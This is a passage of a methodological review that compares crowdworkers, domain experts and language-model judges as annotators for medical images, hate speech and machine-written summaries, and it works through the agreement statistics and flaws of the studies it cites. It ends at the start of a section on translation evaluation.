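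Hasan and colleagues also overstate the savings. They estimate that eight votes for each of the 1,511 images would cost less than $300 if players saw equal numbers of training and test images. In the actual game, three quarters of the answers were on training images, so the cost would be about $590. They say one expert would need 215 hours to label the test set at 8.5 seconds per image, but 1,511 images at that speed would take about 3.6 hours.

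Experts in different studies can differ by more than the crowd's lead over them. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) compared experts and "nonexperts" on a Vienna training website with the same seven lesion types. Eight nonexperts voting together were right 68.5% of the time, and a single expert 68.4%. These experts scored six points below the dermatologists in Hasan and colleagues' comparison, where the crowd led by only 3.5 points. The mix of images may explain part of the gap between the experts, since ordinary moles made up only 22% of the images in Vienna.

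The Vienna "nonexperts" were not lay people either. The study counted participants as experts only if they had more than ten years' experience with a dermatoscope, the magnifying device used for such images. Of everyone who registered, 44% were board-certified dermatologists and 26% were training to become one. The group of eight caught slightly more malignant lesions than a single expert (76.9% against 74.0%) but correctly cleared fewer benign ones (80.1% against 85.8%).

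### Rare findings and headline accuracy

High accuracy is weaker evidence of labelling skill when most items have the same correct label. Mavandadi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Medical Image Analysis and Diagnosis through Crowd-Sourced Games*, built a game in which players used a syringe to "kill" red blood cells infected with malaria and collected the rest as healthy. Players first had to reach 99% accuracy on 261 training cells. The combined answers of 19 players were correct for 99.0% of 5,055 test cells. Only 471 of those cells were infected, so labelling every cell healthy would have been 90.7% accurate.

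The players did much better, finding 95.1% of the infected cells and wrongly flagging only 0.6% of the healthy ones. But the gold labels came mainly from one infectious disease expert, and the scores are for cells, not patients. A pathologist typically has to inspect at least 1,000 cells before declaring a blood sample free of malaria. At their false alarm rate, the players would flag about six of every 1,000 cells from a healthy person as infected. Mavandadi and colleagues expect diagnosing patients to be easier than judging single cells, but it would still require a rule for telling a light infection from these false alarms.

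The mix of items can greatly affect kappa. In *A Virtual Reading Center Model Using Crowdsourcing to Grade Photographs for Trachoma*, Brady, Cockrell and colleagues (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers look for trachoma, an infectious eye disease that causes small bumps on the inside of the upper eyelid. Seven workers graded each photograph from 0 (definitely no disease) to 3 (definitely disease). The researchers dropped the highest and lowest grades and counted the photograph as positive if the other five added up to at least 4.

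| Share of photographs with trachoma | Cases found | Healthy eyelids cleared | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 87% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 91% | 84% | 0.16 |

The workers were slightly less accurate on the second set, but only about 21 of the 196 photographs they flagged there showed the disease.

### Failure on glaucoma

In *Crowdsourcing as a Screening Tool to Detect Clinical Features*, Mitry, Peto and colleagues (2015) gave Mechanical Turk workers photographs of the optic disc, the point at the back of the eye where the optic nerve begins. Workers read a description of the signs of glaucoma, saw four example images and decided whether each disc looked normal. Twenty workers judged each of 127 images. The researchers ran the task four times, twice with any workers and twice with workers who had a good record on the platform.

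In every run, the majority was right on all 54 abnormal discs but on only 8% to 36% of the 73 normal ones. Individual workers had correctly labelled 36% to 44% of the normal discs, so voting made the results worse, as the jury theorem predicts. In three of the four runs, the majority was less accurate over all 127 images than a single worker. Choosing workers with a good record made no significant difference.

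Mitry and colleagues suggest that future instructions should explain the range of normal discs instead of concentrating on abnormal features. *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images* reports better results on other photographs of the eye after a short training exercise. Workers correctly identified 87% of the abnormal images and 71% of the normal ones. The two studies used different images, so comparing them cannot show how much the training helped.

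Crowds have also struggled with drawing. In *Crowdsourcing airway annotations in chest computed tomography images*, workers outlined airways on chest scans, and 57.2% of their results were unusable even after the researchers revised the instructions. *Applications of crowdsourcing in health* (Wazny, 2018) describes a study in which even graduate students of medical imaging averaged 39.5% correct diagnoses.

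### Correcting a shared bias

If workers see disease too often, a researcher can measure the bias on images with known labels and correct for it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, asked people how likely it was that a white blood cell was a blast, a type of cell that matters in diagnosing leukemia. They then fitted a correction for each person:

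log-odds of the corrected probability = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

An α between 0 and 1 makes an overconfident person's answers less extreme, and a negative β lowers the probabilities given by someone who sees blasts too readily. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, a stated probability of 80% becomes 42%, so the answer counts slightly against a blast. The researchers averaged the corrected probabilities and labelled the cell a blast if the average was above 50%.

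The correction raised the crowd's accuracy from 81.6% to 85.1% on Mechanical Turk and from 88.3% to 96.7% on DiagnosUs. Before the correction, the DiagnosUs crowd identified all 150 blasts but called 23% of the other cells blasts. Afterwards, it missed one blast and mislabelled 6% of the other cells.

These scores used about 74 answers per image on Mechanical Turk and 52 on DiagnosUs. With nine answers per image, accuracy on DiagnosUs rose from 82.6% to 89.0%. Three specialists had agreed on every image, so a hospital's full set would probably be harder. Of the 75 DiagnosUs players who gave an occupation, 87% worked or studied in medicine. The two crowds also had different prizes and amounts of feedback, so medical experience may not explain the difference in their scores.

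Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the labels, a step Duggan and colleagues had left for future work. On new images, the correction raised the classifiers' accuracy from 89.2% to 96.0% with DiagnosUs labels, but only from 86.0% to 86.9% with Mechanical Turk labels.

A classifier can also estimate each annotator's reliability during training. *Learning from crowds in digital pathology using scalable variational Gaussian processes* (López-Pérez, Amgad and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to breast-cancer images labelled by medical students and recent graduates. Its classifier was competitive with one trained on labels that pathologists had made or corrected.

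### Sending experts only some of the images

A crowd can also reduce experts' work. Duggan and colleagues found that the crowd matched the gold standard on 96% of the test clips where at least 80% of its votes agreed. They propose accepting the crowd's label on such clips and sending experts only the disputed ones.

Using agreement to decide which labels experts check works only if workers disagree on the cases the crowd gets wrong. Mitry and colleagues' glaucoma study included normal discs that none of the 20 workers called normal. A rule based on agreement would have accepted the wrong label for these discs without expert review.

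Mavandadi and colleagues had the same problem when they used software to label cells first. The software labelled all 5,055 blood cells, and the 459 cells with the least certain labels went to players. The combined system was 98.5% accurate, and players had to label less than a tenth of the cells. But it found only 89.4% of the infected cells, compared with 95.1% when players labelled everything. The published figures imply that players never saw about 44 infected cells because the software had labelled them healthy with high confidence.

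For a rare disease, researchers can instead send experts only the images that the crowd calls positive. Brady and colleagues tried this on 1,150 new eyelid photographs. A skilled grader reread the 205 that the workers flagged, which cut the grader's work by 82%. The system estimated that 2.70% of the photographs showed trachoma, close to the true figure of 2.87%.

That match is partly luck. The system found about 25 of the 33 true cases and wrongly added about six, so its errors nearly cancelled out. The paper's abstract appears to swap the two accuracy rates, giving 99% for cases found and 76% for healthy eyelids correctly identified. An error of this size may be acceptable in a survey that decides whether a district needs treatment, but not in diagnosing individual patients.

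In recent work on chest X-rays, software often produces the first labels by extracting findings from radiologists' written reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from two widely used public datasets, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model extracted the labels and three chest radiologists independently reviewed each case. The 17 radiologists could choose how many cases to take, much as crowdworkers do. They saw the suggested labels along with the images, which may have made them more likely to accept a plausible mistake.

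## Hate speech labelled by activists and by crowdworkers

No test comparable to the laboratory test for skin cancer can settle whether a tweet is sexist, so a researcher who wants expert labels for hate speech first has to decide what the experts should know. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, chose feminist and anti-racism activists for their theoretical and practical knowledge of the subject. Crowdworkers labelled far more of the same tweets as hate speech than the activists did.

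### Labels for 6,909 tweets

The tweets came from a larger collection that Waseem and a colleague had built by searching for 17 terms. Annotators labelled each tweet racist, sexist, both or neither. The activists had a list of criteria, and a tweet that met any one of them counted as hate speech. They could skip tweets they were unsure about. Waseem then recruited unscreened workers on CrowdFlower to label the tweets the activists had not skipped. These workers could not skip any, and Waseem doesn't say whether they saw the same criteria.

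| Share of tweets (%) | Racist | Sexist | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 | 84.2 |
| Workers, majority vote | 5.8 | 19.0 | 1.5 | 71.9 |
| Workers, unanimous tweets only | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.1 | 85.2 |

The workers' majority vote labelled 26% of the tweets as racist, sexist or both, compared with 15% for the activists. The kappa between the vote and the activists' labels was 0.34. This kappa and the shares in the table imply that the two agreed on about 76% of tweets. Labelling every tweet "neither" would have matched the activists on 84%, though with a kappa of 0.

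Kappa with the activists rose to 0.70 on tweets where the workers were unanimous. Waseem therefore suggests that experts could concentrate on the tweets the workers disagreed on. Waseem doesn't report how many tweets the workers labelled unanimously, so it is hard to judge how much work this would save. Some errors would also escape review. If the activists used the four labels in their usual proportions on the unanimously labelled tweets, a kappa of 0.70 means they still disagreed with the workers on about 8% of them.

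For privacy reasons, Waseem treated all the activists as a single annotator, so we don't know how well they agreed with one another. The crowdworkers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57, well above the agreement between their majority label and the activists' label. The workers seem to have shared an idea of hate speech that differed from the activists'.

Knowledgeable annotators do not necessarily agree with each other either. Waseem and the same colleague had already labelled 2,876 of these tweets themselves. The new labels, from both activists and workers, had a mean kappa of 0.14 with the old ones, mostly because the two researchers had seen hate speech where the new annotators did not. Kappa may be so low partly because only 96 of the shared tweets are listed as racist or sexist. Waseem also thinks the researchers' personal biases may have affected the earlier labels.

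### Classifiers tested on their own group's labels

Waseem trained classifiers on each set of labels and concluded that expert labels produce better systems. The best F1 scores were about 91 out of 100 with the activists' labels and 84 to 86 with the workers'. But Waseem appears to have tested each classifier on held-out labels from the same group that labelled its training data, so the scores measure how predictable each group's labels were. If a group had called every tweet containing a certain word sexist, and no others, a classifier could have learned its labels almost perfectly, even if many of them were wrong.

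The activists' labels were also easier to predict because more of them were "neither". Waseem's baseline scored 77.8 on the activists' labels and 70.8 on the workers'. These are exactly the scores of a program that answers "neither" every time. If a share p of tweets are "neither", and each category's F1 counts in proportion to its size, that program scores

weighted F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

which gives 0.778 for p = 0.848 and 0.708 for p = 0.798. The second value of p is higher than the 71.9% in the table of the workers' labels, and Waseem doesn't explain the difference.

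Using features from the tweets' words and characters, the classifier trained on activists' labels beat this baseline by 13.5 points, and the one trained on crowdworkers' labels beat it by 15.6. But the classifier trained on activists' labels closed more of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, 61% against 53%. Which classifier did better therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure shows whose labels are right.

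The high overall scores also hide weak results on hate speech. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained their own classifier on the activists' labels. Its F1 was 0.94 for "neither", but only 0.67 for sexism, 0.65 for racism and 0.59 for tweets with both.

A fairer comparison would test both classifiers on labels from a third source. Waseem ran the best system on the earlier dataset, but did not report separate results for training on activists' and workers' labels.

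### Dialect

People may know more about hate speech than the average crowdworker because they have studied a written definition, been a target of abuse, or grown up with a post's dialect. Activists may have any of this knowledge, and Waseem's experiment cannot show which kind mattered.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Perspective, a Google-affiliated tool trained on crowd labels, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although the two sentences are equally harmless to speakers of the dialect.

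The researchers estimated from the wording how likely each tweet in two large crowd-labelled collections was to be in the dialect. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. The correlations alone don't prove that the workers were wrong, since the people who built the collections searched for particular words and may have picked up different kinds of tweets in each dialect.

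Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same association. Among tweets that workers had not called offensive, one classifier wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% compared with 87.5%), so the problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

Sap and colleagues then had Mechanical Turk workers label 1,351 tweets, with five labels per tweet in each of three conditions. Workers saw only the tweet in the first condition, the tweet and its likely dialect in the second, and the tweet with instructions to consider the author's likely race in the third. They could answer yes, maybe or no.

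| "Yes" answers for tweets in African American English (%) | Tweet only | Likely dialect shown | Likely race suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

All of these reductions were significant except the effect of showing the dialect on whether workers were offended themselves. A line of context can therefore change lay people's labels considerably. Whether the labels became more accurate is less clear, because Sap and colleagues did not compare them with fluent speakers' judgments. Three quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

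Using activists' labels doesn't remove the racial disparity either. Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on tweets whose wording was typical of mostly Black or mostly white neighborhoods. It classified 2.3% of the first group and 1.2% of the second as sexist. Some of this gap may come from differences in vocabulary, since a common sexist insult appeared over three times as often in the first group. The classifier may also have made mistakes that the activists would not have made.

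### Knowledge of a community

For *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues hired experts from the community they were studying. The researchers wanted to detect expressions of aggression, loss and substance use in 1,851 tweets with images from young people in Chicago, many of whom had ties to gangs. A local violence prevention organization found them two African American experts, a man from the community and an outreach worker. The researchers did not tell the experts how to define aggression or the other categories.

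The comparison group was two social work students, one African American and one white. They had much more preparation than a typical crowdworker. They learned about local gangs and rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and received feedback on 100 practice posts.

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets marked by each student (%) | 2.9 and 4.8 | 15.9 and 15.3 | 11.7 and 17.2 |
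| Tweets marked by each community expert (%) | 13.4 and 20.3 | 18.6 and 11.8 | 12.6 and 12.3 |
| Correlation between the students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between the two groups | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The groups differed mainly on aggression. In 95% of their disagreements about it, the experts saw aggression and the students did not. Many of these tweets showed hand gestures. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows loyalty, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Gestures did not significantly affect whether students marked a tweet as aggressive. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

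In interviews, the experts explained other details that an outsider would miss. One recognized a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and labelled the tweet as loss. Both recognized a drawing of several faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed.

Even so, trained outsiders did well on two of the three categories. On loss, the students' combined labels matched the experts' combined labels more closely than the experts' labels matched each other. The experts also disagreed about hand gestures and admitted choosing some labels by mistake. Each group had only two people, so individual habits could explain part of any difference.

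The two groups may also have differed on aggression because they feared different mistakes, so they might have labelled a post differently even if they had understood it in the same way. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts marked more tweets as aggressive because missing a threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have hesitated to apply a label that fits a stereotype of young Black people.

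Waseem's activists marked less hate speech than the crowd, while Patton's community experts marked more aggression than the students. *ModelCitizens* (2025) finds that the direction of the difference can vary within one task. People outside the targeted group rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did, but posts about Asians as less toxic. Raising or lowering the toxicity threshold for all posts therefore could not correct the outsiders' labels.

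Group members also differ among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, criticizes comparisons of insiders and outsiders for treating all members of a group as alike. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) focuses on posts where experience is most likely to matter. These posts contain no slurs and look like policy concerns or cultural commentary to most readers, but someone from the targeted group may well understand them differently. Because the posts are unusual, the study treats its effect sizes as an upper limit for ordinary collections of posts.

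### Keeping each annotator's answer

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that a majority vote discards this sort of knowledge. People like Patton's community experts are rare on crowd platforms, so other workers would outvote them. Voting can also make labels inconsistent. If different workers label two posts containing the same phrase, one majority may call its post hateful and the other may not, even though each worker is consistent.

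CrowdTruth also preserves disagreement, but as a single score for each sentence. Davani and colleagues instead keep track of who gave which answer. Their model processes every post with one shared network and has a separate output for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. If a user needs a single answer, the model takes a majority vote of its predictions for all annotators.

The model was tested on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. Its F1 was 59.5, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority votes. It raised fewer false alarms (precision of 59.0 against 49.5) but missed more hate speech (recall of 60.0 against 68.8), so a platform might reasonably prefer either.

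With all 82 annotators, the new model did better on only two of six emotions in Reddit posts. After the researchers dropped annotators who had labelled few posts, it did better on four, but most of the differences were within the normal variation between runs.

The separate outputs are more useful for finding doubtful cases. On the Gab posts, the predicted answers varied much more when the model's final label was wrong (average variance 0.170) than when it was right (0.049). A platform could send posts with a wide spread of predictions to human moderators.

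This method can represent only the people who supplied labels. If nobody in the pool knows what a gesture means, none of the outputs will reflect that meaning. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that three post-labelling fixes failed to restore accuracy on contested posts, and recommends including the affected communities among the annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators whose labels tend to agree, which could reveal a minority view but not one missing from the pool.

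### Personal views and written rules

A social media company still has to decide whether to remove a post. Davani and colleagues accept that some uses require a single answer, and would combine the annotators' views at the end. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, think researchers should decide before labelling starts whether they want a single answer or a range of views. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask people for their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they ask people to apply a written rule and set their own views aside. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs the prescriptive kind. Disagreement about how to apply the rule is then a problem to fix, whereas in descriptive annotation the researcher may want to record disagreement.

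In an experiment to show the difference, Röttger and colleagues assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Earlier annotators had split two to one on each tweet.

| Instructions | Average agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
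| Apply a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

Crowdworkers given a short definition of hate speech disagreed about as much as those who gave their own opinions, and on much the same tweets. Those given detailed guidelines applied a definition very consistently, so researchers may be able to teach at least this part of an activist's expertise. Their agreement doesn't show that the definition was good.

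The distinction also exposes a weakness in Waseem's comparison. The activists used criteria from Waseem's earlier project with a colleague. Röttger and colleagues count eleven criteria and note that several require personal judgment, such as whether a hashtag is "problematic". When a worker and an activist disagreed, therefore, one of them may have misapplied a criterion, or they may have had different opinions.

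Whether subjective labels can have experts therefore depends on what annotators have to decide. Nobody is an expert on what another person finds hateful, so in a survey of opinions the researcher's main problem is whom to ask. But some people apply a written rule better than others. And some disputes that look like differences of opinion are about facts, such as whether a card came from a prison, which a person from the community is more likely to know.

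Applying a rule often requires local knowledge too. To apply a ban on direct attacks on protected groups, for example, an annotator has to be able to tell whether a phrase is an attack. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), researchers turned a platform's policy into a labelling scheme, then recruited 36 annotators with native or near-native language skills and knowledge of local usage.

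Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice of rule may ignore minority views if marginalized people have no part in it. A written rule at least lets outsiders see and challenge that choice. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends recording which guideline justifies each label, so that others can check how annotators applied the rule. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues note that annotators with firm ideas of their own may struggle to follow strict guidelines. Their method splits the decision into smaller questions and asks annotators to justify their answers.

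### Crowds, experts and language models

More recent studies add language models to the comparison. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, used 498 discussion threads from banned Reddit forums. Annotators marked comments that inappropriately targeted a person or group and recorded the target. Five crowdworkers and a version of GPT-3 labelled every thread. The three researchers, serving as the experts, labelled only 39 threads, containing 248 comments.

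The experts had an average kappa of 0.58 with one another on whether a comment targeted anyone, and individual workers had 0.36. The workers' majority vote also had a kappa of 0.58 with the experts' joint label, so the crowd agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves. This is a good result for the crowd, given that the experts had written and discussed the guidelines. However, it again compares combined votes with individuals.

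GPT-3's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.40. It marked about 75% of the comments as targeting someone, while the experts marked 55%. It often wrongly labelled jokes and mild sarcasm as attacks. The model dates from 2022, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Even the experts sometimes disagreed about what a writer meant. One thread's title combined a slur for gay men with the words "pride month", and the experts disagreed partly over whether the writer was insulting gay people or reclaiming the slur. The researchers had not chosen any of the annotators for their experience of such language.

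In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) found closer agreement between a crowd and an expert. They collected German TikTok comments and asked annotators whether each one referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. In a pilot with a single overall question, the annotators' kappa had been only 0.175.

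Six workers who had passed a qualification test labelled the comments, and an expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the workers' answers. The expert matched the workers' majority on 88.3% of these, with a kappa of 0.73, more than twice the kappa in Waseem's study. Agreement was 96.3% where the workers had been unanimous and 71.8% where they had split. These results support Waseem's idea of sending disputed items to experts, at least when the workers are screened and the questions are clear, but they rely on one expert's judgment.

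Hakimi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label the full pool of 25,974 comments for $28. Classifiers trained on these labels did better than those trained on 3,800 comments that workers had labelled for $316. Only one worker labelled each of those 3,800 comments, so the human-trained classifiers did not benefit from majority voting. The test labels were the workers' majority votes, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-5.2 judges hostility better than the crowd.

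The wording of the task affected the model as well as the workers. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the pool as hostile when given the two questions and 30.2% when given one overall question. With the single question, its labels no longer had an advantage as training data.

Language models can also agree with one another without agreeing with experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested models as judges of replies to hateful posts. When two of them, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, compared replies for coherence, their kappa with each other was 0.764, but OLMo's kappa with human experts was 0.214. The models also agreed with one another on whether a reply was suitable, but their agreement with the experts was close to zero.

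## Rating machine-written summaries and translations

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) found that experts and crowdworkers gave almost unrelated scores to the same short news summaries. Differing values, which may explain disagreements about hate speech, are a less likely cause of disagreement about whether a summary repeats itself or gets a fact wrong. The crowdworkers' scores were reliable (consistent), since the workers agreed with one another fairly well, but the scores did not measure what the researchers wanted to know.

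### Two panels and 1,600 summaries

Sixteen computer systems each summarized the same 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Coherence: the sentences build on one another.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement.
- Fluency: each sentence is well formed.
- Relevance: the summary includes only the important information.

Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary. The workers lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, and earned about $12 an hour. The three experts were not professional editors, but they knew the field's criteria well because they had written about automatic summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Fabbri and colleagues hired them partly because Gillick and Liu (2010),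 in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, had found that non-experts could not reproduce experts' ranking of summarization systems.

Both panels had the same instructions, but the correlation between their average scores was close to zero. Fabbri and colleagues give three examples, all about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover:

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
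|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Workers | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Workers | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Repeats words ("camera camera camera") | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Workers | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The workers' average scores barely changed when a summary contained an absurd error. Fabbri and colleagues also say that the workers mistook repeated words in one summary for a factual problem, but this is less clear, since the workers gave that summary its lowest score for fluency.

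Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the workers and 0.41 among the experts after their first round. The experts, who could now see one another's scores, then reviewed those that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. This raised their alpha to 0.71.

### Ruling out random noise

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed the data and found that the workers had not been clicking carelessly. Careless clicking would produce scores that do not correlate with anything, including other workers' scores.

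| Correlation | Experts' average with workers' average | One worker with the other four | One expert with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Consistency | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Fluency | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Relevance | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

On relevance, the workers agreed with one another slightly better than the experts did, even though only the experts had seen each other's scores.

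The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliable an average of several raters is. If two single raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For coherence, the ratings of two individual workers correlate at 0.493. The average of five workers therefore has a reliability of (5 × 0.493) / (1 + 4 × 0.493) = 0.83, meaning it should correlate at about 0.83 with the average of another five workers of the same kind. The experts' average has a reliability of 0.79. If the two panels measured the same thing and differed only in random error, their averages would correlate at about √(0.83 × 0.79) = 0.81. They actually correlate at 0.04, and the usual correction for noise, dividing by 0.81, raises this only to 0.05.

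Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared the expert and worker panels' median scores and found alpha values of 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. Alpha falls when two panels use different parts of the scale, so the negative values don't mean that the workers preferred the summaries the experts disliked. For fluency, the experts' median score was 5 on 86% of the summaries, while the workers' most common score was 4.

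### Differences between systems and between articles

Researchers built this collection to find out which systems write better summaries, so Narayanan measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between systems. This measure, called eta squared, is the share of the total variance that lies between group averages when the 1,600 scores are sorted into 16 groups, one for each system. Sorting the same scores into 100 groups by article gives the share that comes from differences between articles.

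Group averages differ a little even when the scores are unrelated to the groups. By chance, the groups are expected to explain a share of the variance in scores equal to the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of scores minus one. That is 15/1,599, or 0.9%, for systems and 99/1,599, or 6.2%, for articles.

| Share of variance (%) | Between systems: experts | Between systems: workers | Between articles: experts | Between articles: workers |
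|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 30.0 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Consistency | 33.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 15.5 |
| Fluency | 24.2 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Relevance | 17.9 | 1.2 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| Expected by chance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The experts thought some systems were much better than others, giving one an average of 4.18 for coherence and another 2.28. The workers' averages for the 16 systems differed no more than chance would produce, so their scores were useless for ranking them.

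The workers tended to score all the summaries of some articles higher than those of others. Narayanan concludes that they were responding to something an article's summaries had in common. But this explains only a small part of their agreement. A reliability of 0.83 means that about 83% of the variance in the workers' averages is shared between workers. Articles and systems together account for at most 17 percentage points of that. The rest, about two thirds of the variance, must come from differences between summaries of the same article. The workers agreed that some of these were better than others, but they did not consistently favor any system or the summaries the experts preferred.

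It is not known what the workers were responding to. An error in the data could also produce this pattern. If the workers' scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right article, the workers would still agree with one another and the differences between articles would remain, but the differences between systems would disappear, along with most of the agreement with the experts. There is no direct evidence of such an error. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published agreement among workers, but such mislabelling would not change that figure.

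### Other possible causes

The workers might have been rewarding long summaries, or short ones. But their scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.01 and 0.09).

Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which workers formed one general impression of a summary and let it affect all four scores. There is some evidence for this, since the workers' scores for different qualities had an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the experts. However, if the workers' general impressions had been like the experts', the two panels' overall averages should have agreed, and Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between them.

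The experts' second round remains a possible cause, because the workers had no equivalent. Seeing other people's scores increases agreement. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three student researchers rated summaries of opinions about products, and their agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86 after they discussed the scores that differed by two points or more. Raters can come to agree in this way without becoming more accurate.

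Still, the second round probably cannot explain the whole gap. It targeted only large disagreements, and language models that were not given the experts' scores also agree with the experts much better than the workers do. Comparing the workers' scores with the experts' first-round scores would test this more directly. The panels differed in both their members and their procedure, so Narayanan argues that the result is not evidence about the workers' skill.

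### A language model judged against each panel

Researchers often use a language model judge to score texts in place of a human rater, and check it by comparing its scores with people's. Narayanan had six sizes of the model Qwen2.5 rate all 1,600 summaries, then compared their ratings with each panel's. Model size is measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Correlation with experts | Correlation with workers | Variance between systems (%) |
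|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 23.3 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 31.5 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 30.4 |
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 39.5 |

The experts' average score predicts the workers' scores no better than the largest model does, so the workers' scores alone would wrongly suggest that the judge was worthless and that a larger model was no better. The model's agreement with humans depends on which humans the researcher asks. Even the largest model agreed with the experts much less than a single expert did, whose scores correlated at 0.76 with those of the other two.

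Haldar and colleagues found similar results with two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The models' alpha with the experts was between 0.47 and 0.65 on coherence, consistency and relevance, far higher than the workers'. On fluency it was −0.38 for Gemma and −0.19 for Qwen. Both models ranked the summaries in somewhat the same order as the experts but scored them too harshly. This may be partly because they had been instructed to penalize capitalization errors, and every summary in the collection is in lower case.

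Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models whether summaries contradicted their source, and ran each model three times. Llama 3.1 often changed its answer between runs, with an alpha of only 0.33 with itself. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on summaries that contradicted their source and on those that didn't, was 59.1%. When they turned off the randomness in the model's word choice so that it would always give the same answer, its accuracy was 58.4%. A majority vote over the three varying runs reached 61.4%.

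### Professional translators and crowdworkers

The translation study *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) separates the effect of the raters from the effect of the rating method more clearly. It used texts from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. It compared ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including three human translations into German and two into English.

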